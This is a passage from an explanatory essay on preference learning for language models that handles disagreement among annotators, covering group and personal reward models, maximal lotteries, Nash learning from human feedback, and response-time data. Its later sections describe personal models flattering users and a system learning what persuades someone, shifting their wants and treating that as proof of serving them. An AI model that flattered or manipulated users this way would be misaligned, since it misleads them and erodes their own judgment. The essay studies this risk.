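| The same, with extra weight on minorities | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| Minority specialist | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

On DSP, the standard model usually favoured the reply that minority users had rejected. PAFO mostly corrected this, with almost no loss of accuracy for the majority. On Personal-LLM, however, PAFO did only slightly better than giving minority users extra weight, which also helped both groups. The percentages for that dataset are consistent with a test set of 300 minority comparisons. If that is the size, PAFO's lead among minority users is five comparisons.

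Real annotators may also fall into less distinct groups than DSP's users, each of whom had an assigned preference type. In a preliminary experiment with a small language model, Shashidhar and colleagues sorted 21 annotators of Reddit summaries into two groups by their choices and trained a reward model for each group. These models were right 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for one model trained on everybody, so none of the three did much better than guessing.

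Developers can also represent disagreement without putting annotators into groups. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits a small set of reward models and weights them so that their combined votes match the proportions in the data. In the five-annotator example, giving 60% of the weight to a model that ranks the responses A, B, C and 40% to one that ranks them B, C, A reproduces all three win rates, which no single set of scores can do. The models need not correspond to real groups, though, because different mixtures of rankings can produce the same win rates.

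The developer then has to decide how to use the set. The assistant could show a reply from each model, write a statement that most people would accept, let the user pick a model, or draw one at random according to the weights. On assisted dying, showing several replies gives everyone both sides, while a random draw gives half the users one verdict and half the other.

### A reward model for each person

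Many disagreements don't need a collective answer, because different people can receive different replies. A chatbot given each student's circumstances could describe the Pell Grant only to those who needed it. Average utility would then be 10, compared with 9.2 if everyone got the information and 8 if nobody did.

Training a separate reward model for every user would take far more data than most users provide. A simpler approach gives everyone the same components and learns only each person's weights:

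score for user u = w_u1 × r_1 + w_u2 × r_2 + …

If r_1 scores frankness and r_2 scores warmth, a few comparisons may be enough to estimate how much a user cares about each. Variational preference learning, which Sriyash Poddar and colleagues published in 2024, is more flexible. It infers a hidden summary of a user's tastes from their earlier choices and gives it to the reward model as an extra input.

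A reward model that represents disagreement does not always predict users' choices better. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, variational preference learning predicted minority users' choices correctly 50.3% of the time on Personal-LLM and 30.9% on DSP, slightly worse than the standard model on both. It was also slightly worse for the majority. Zhao and colleagues were testing a competing method, but they plausibly attribute the result to common preferences dominating the training loss even when the model has information about the user.

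*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) avoids retraining by putting a person's past comparisons in the model's input. The model uses them as examples to predict the person's next choice. In a test with simulated people, a small GPT-2 model was right 92.5% of the time for people like those in its training data, but only 69.4% of the time for people with a new kind of preference.

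Sun and colleagues trace the drop to the flattening of the Bradley–Terry curve. If we record a choice as +1 or −1, the average over many choices with the same utility gap is

average choice = tanh(gap / 2)

A gap of 1 gives an average of 0.46, and a gap of 4 gives 0.96. The simple model they analyse can only multiply such averages by fixed numbers. Multiplying by 2.16 recovers the first gap but turns the second into 2.1 instead of 4. They prove that a one-layer model of this type will mispredict some people however many choices it is given.

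The paper calls this a fundamental limit on learning from choices, but the proof doesn't support a claim that strong. A more flexible model could reverse the curve to recover the gap, since in this example one person's average choice determines the gap exactly. In practice, though, few users make enough comparisons to estimate that average well.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that personal models serve people with minority tastes better without harming anyone else, and let people define their own preferences instead of having the majority's imposed on them. It cites improvements of 15 to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised writing. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that whether personal models can help some users without harming others depends heavily on the method.

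A personal model may have little data on the very students it should help. A new user has no record, so the model has to rely on what most people choose, which means leaving out the Pell Grant. A student who has never heard of the grant is also unlikely to have made a choice that shows they need it. Gârbacea suggests that a system should ask when it is unsure what a user wants. Asking whether the student is worried about fees might be more useful than a hundred comparisons of writing style.

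A personal model may also flatter people more than a shared one. When annotators split 70–30 over the café plan, the 30% who preferred the warning reduced the score for praise. If the café owner has always chosen praise, a model trained only on the owner's choices has no data to lower that score. On assisted dying, each user could receive the reply they already agree with and never see a good argument for the other side.

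Gârbacea agrees that these dangers are serious and adds that a system which learns what persuades someone could gradually change what they want, then treat their new choices as evidence that it is serving them well. But shared models influence people too. The paper cites an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. Gârbacea concludes that the risks of personalisation are manageable. The proposed safeguards, such as letting users inspect and delete their profiles and requiring some diversity of viewpoints, are sensible, but the paper gives no evidence that they would be enough.

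Effects on other people are harder to handle, because even a perfect model of the user's preferences leaves them out. For example, a café owner might ask for a review that falsely accuses a rival of having mice, and be delighted with a convincing one. The rival has no part in the conversation, so no weight on the owner's preferences can represent the harm to the rival.

Gârbacea therefore proposes limits. Style, tone, length and level of expertise can vary freely between users. Sensitive or value-laden topics need safeguards, and the standards for factual accuracy, safety and harm to third parties must be the same for everybody. Under these limits, the assistant would refuse to write the false review.

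The boundary is less clear in the café plan. Gârbacea counts emphasis among the things that can vary, and a reply could praise the plan for five paragraphs and mention only in the last line that it leaves out rent. The owner might still open the café, even though every sentence was accurate. Somebody has to decide when emphasis becomes misleading, and Gârbacea would leave such boundaries to open deliberation that people can contest. That seems right, but it means personal models still need a collective decision about which preferences they may follow.

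### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

When people must share one policy, a developer can choose it directly from the pairwise preferences. For each pair of responses, define

margin of A over B = share who prefer A to B − share who prefer B to A

A maximal lottery assigns each response a probability so that, if we draw one response from it and one from any other lottery, people on average prefer the first at least as often as the second. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965, and a theorem of von Neumann's implies that such a lottery always exists.

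If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, so in the five-annotator example it picks A, whereas standard reward training ranks B first. Sampling C more often doesn't change the lottery's choice, because that depends on the margins and not on how many times each pair appears.

When three responses form a cycle, the lottery gives each one a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. If the margins are equal, each response has a probability of one third. The 23-person assembly chose between explaining both sides of the assisted dying debate, giving a verdict on request, and declining to answer. The corresponding margins are 3, 7 and 1 votes, so the assistant would explain both sides 27% of the time, give a verdict on request 64% of the time, and decline 9% of the time.

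It isn't practical to list every possible response to a prompt, so Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues presented in 2024, applies the same idea to whole policies. Developers first train a preference model that takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer the first. Unlike a reward model, it can represent a cycle. They then look for the policy with the best result against its strongest opponent:

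choose the policy π that maximises: the lowest P(π preferred to π′) over all rival policies π′

In practice, the policy's responses compete against those from versions of itself, and it learns to produce the ones that win. Training includes a drift penalty, as in ordinary RLHF.

Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Gölz and colleagues that gives the method a strong welfare guarantee. When choices respond sharply to utility, a maximal lottery's distortion is at most about s/2, which matches the lower limit for methods that use one comparison per person. The guarantee also holds with the drift penalty, provided we compare the policy with others that stay equally close to the starting model.

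A worst-case guarantee doesn't ensure a good result in any particular case. In the Pell Grant example, the lottery follows the majority and always leaves out the information that would help low-income students, even though the loss in average utility is well within the guarantee.

If 51% of people prefer the reply that calls assisted dying permissible, a maximal lottery chooses that reply every time, rather than giving each view a share of the replies in proportion to its support. If the split is exactly even, any mixture of the two replies is a maximal lottery, so the rule gives no guidance. A developer who wanted proportional shares would do better to draw from a weighted set of reward models.

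Whether random answers are acceptable depends on the prompt. An assistant can write different goldfish poems for different users without wronging anyone, and users may welcome the variety. But if two students ask the same question about financial aid and only one hears about a grant, the other has a reasonable complaint. The Diamond objection to Harsanyi suggests that a coin toss can be fair when people compete for something that can't be shared, such as a kidney. Information can be shared, so the assistant can tell both students about the grant.

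Random choice seems easiest to defend when every response in the lottery would be acceptable by itself. The developer therefore has to rule out unacceptable responses beforehand, using a standard that doesn't come from the margins. For contested moral questions, showing several answers together often seems better than picking one at random, because the user can see that people disagree.

### Asking annotators for more

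All these designs are limited by what annotators report. If half of all choices favour long replies and half favour short ones, the annotators may be indifferent to length, or half may strongly prefer long replies and the other half short ones. One choice per annotator isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but two are. If each annotator chooses between a long and a short reply for each of two prompts, indifferent annotators will choose the same length twice about half the time, while those with strong preferences will nearly always do so.

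The difference matters to anyone who cares about how utility is distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2. A developer who uses Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them, would choose the first, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. The proofs that two comparisons per annotator are enough for this rely on assumptions about how preferences depend on a response's features. Still, the data may cost nothing extra to collect, because annotators usually make many comparisons already.

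Annotators could also pick the best of three responses. Earlier, we saw two pairs of annotators who split evenly whenever they compared two responses, although only one pair included someone who ranked A first. Asking for the best of three would show which pair that was. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that, under suitable assumptions, answers to such questions reveal almost everything about how preferences vary across a population.

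Response times can show how strongly people feel without any extra questions. Sun and colleagues use a standard model from psychology in which a person gathers evidence until it clearly favours one option. A larger utility gap leads to a faster decision, and the model implies

utility gap = ½ × average choice / average response time

Choices alone barely distinguish a gap of 5 from a gap of 10, but the expected response time falls by half.

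Sun and colleagues tested this on 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. Their model used 16 earlier choices from people it hadn't trained on to predict their new choices. It was correct 63.1% of the time without response times and 70.5% with them. The model also used participants' advance ratings of each food, which would rarely be available for chatbot replies. With simulated people, response times helped with new kinds of preference but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar ones.

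Food choices take little reading, but the time someone spends comparing two long replies depends on reading speed, distractions and how hard the text is. People also differ in how sure they want to be before they answer. By the formula above, someone who waits for twice as much evidence would seem to care half as much. A low-income student who reads slowly about the Pell Grant because the terms are unfamiliar could therefore seem to have little at stake.
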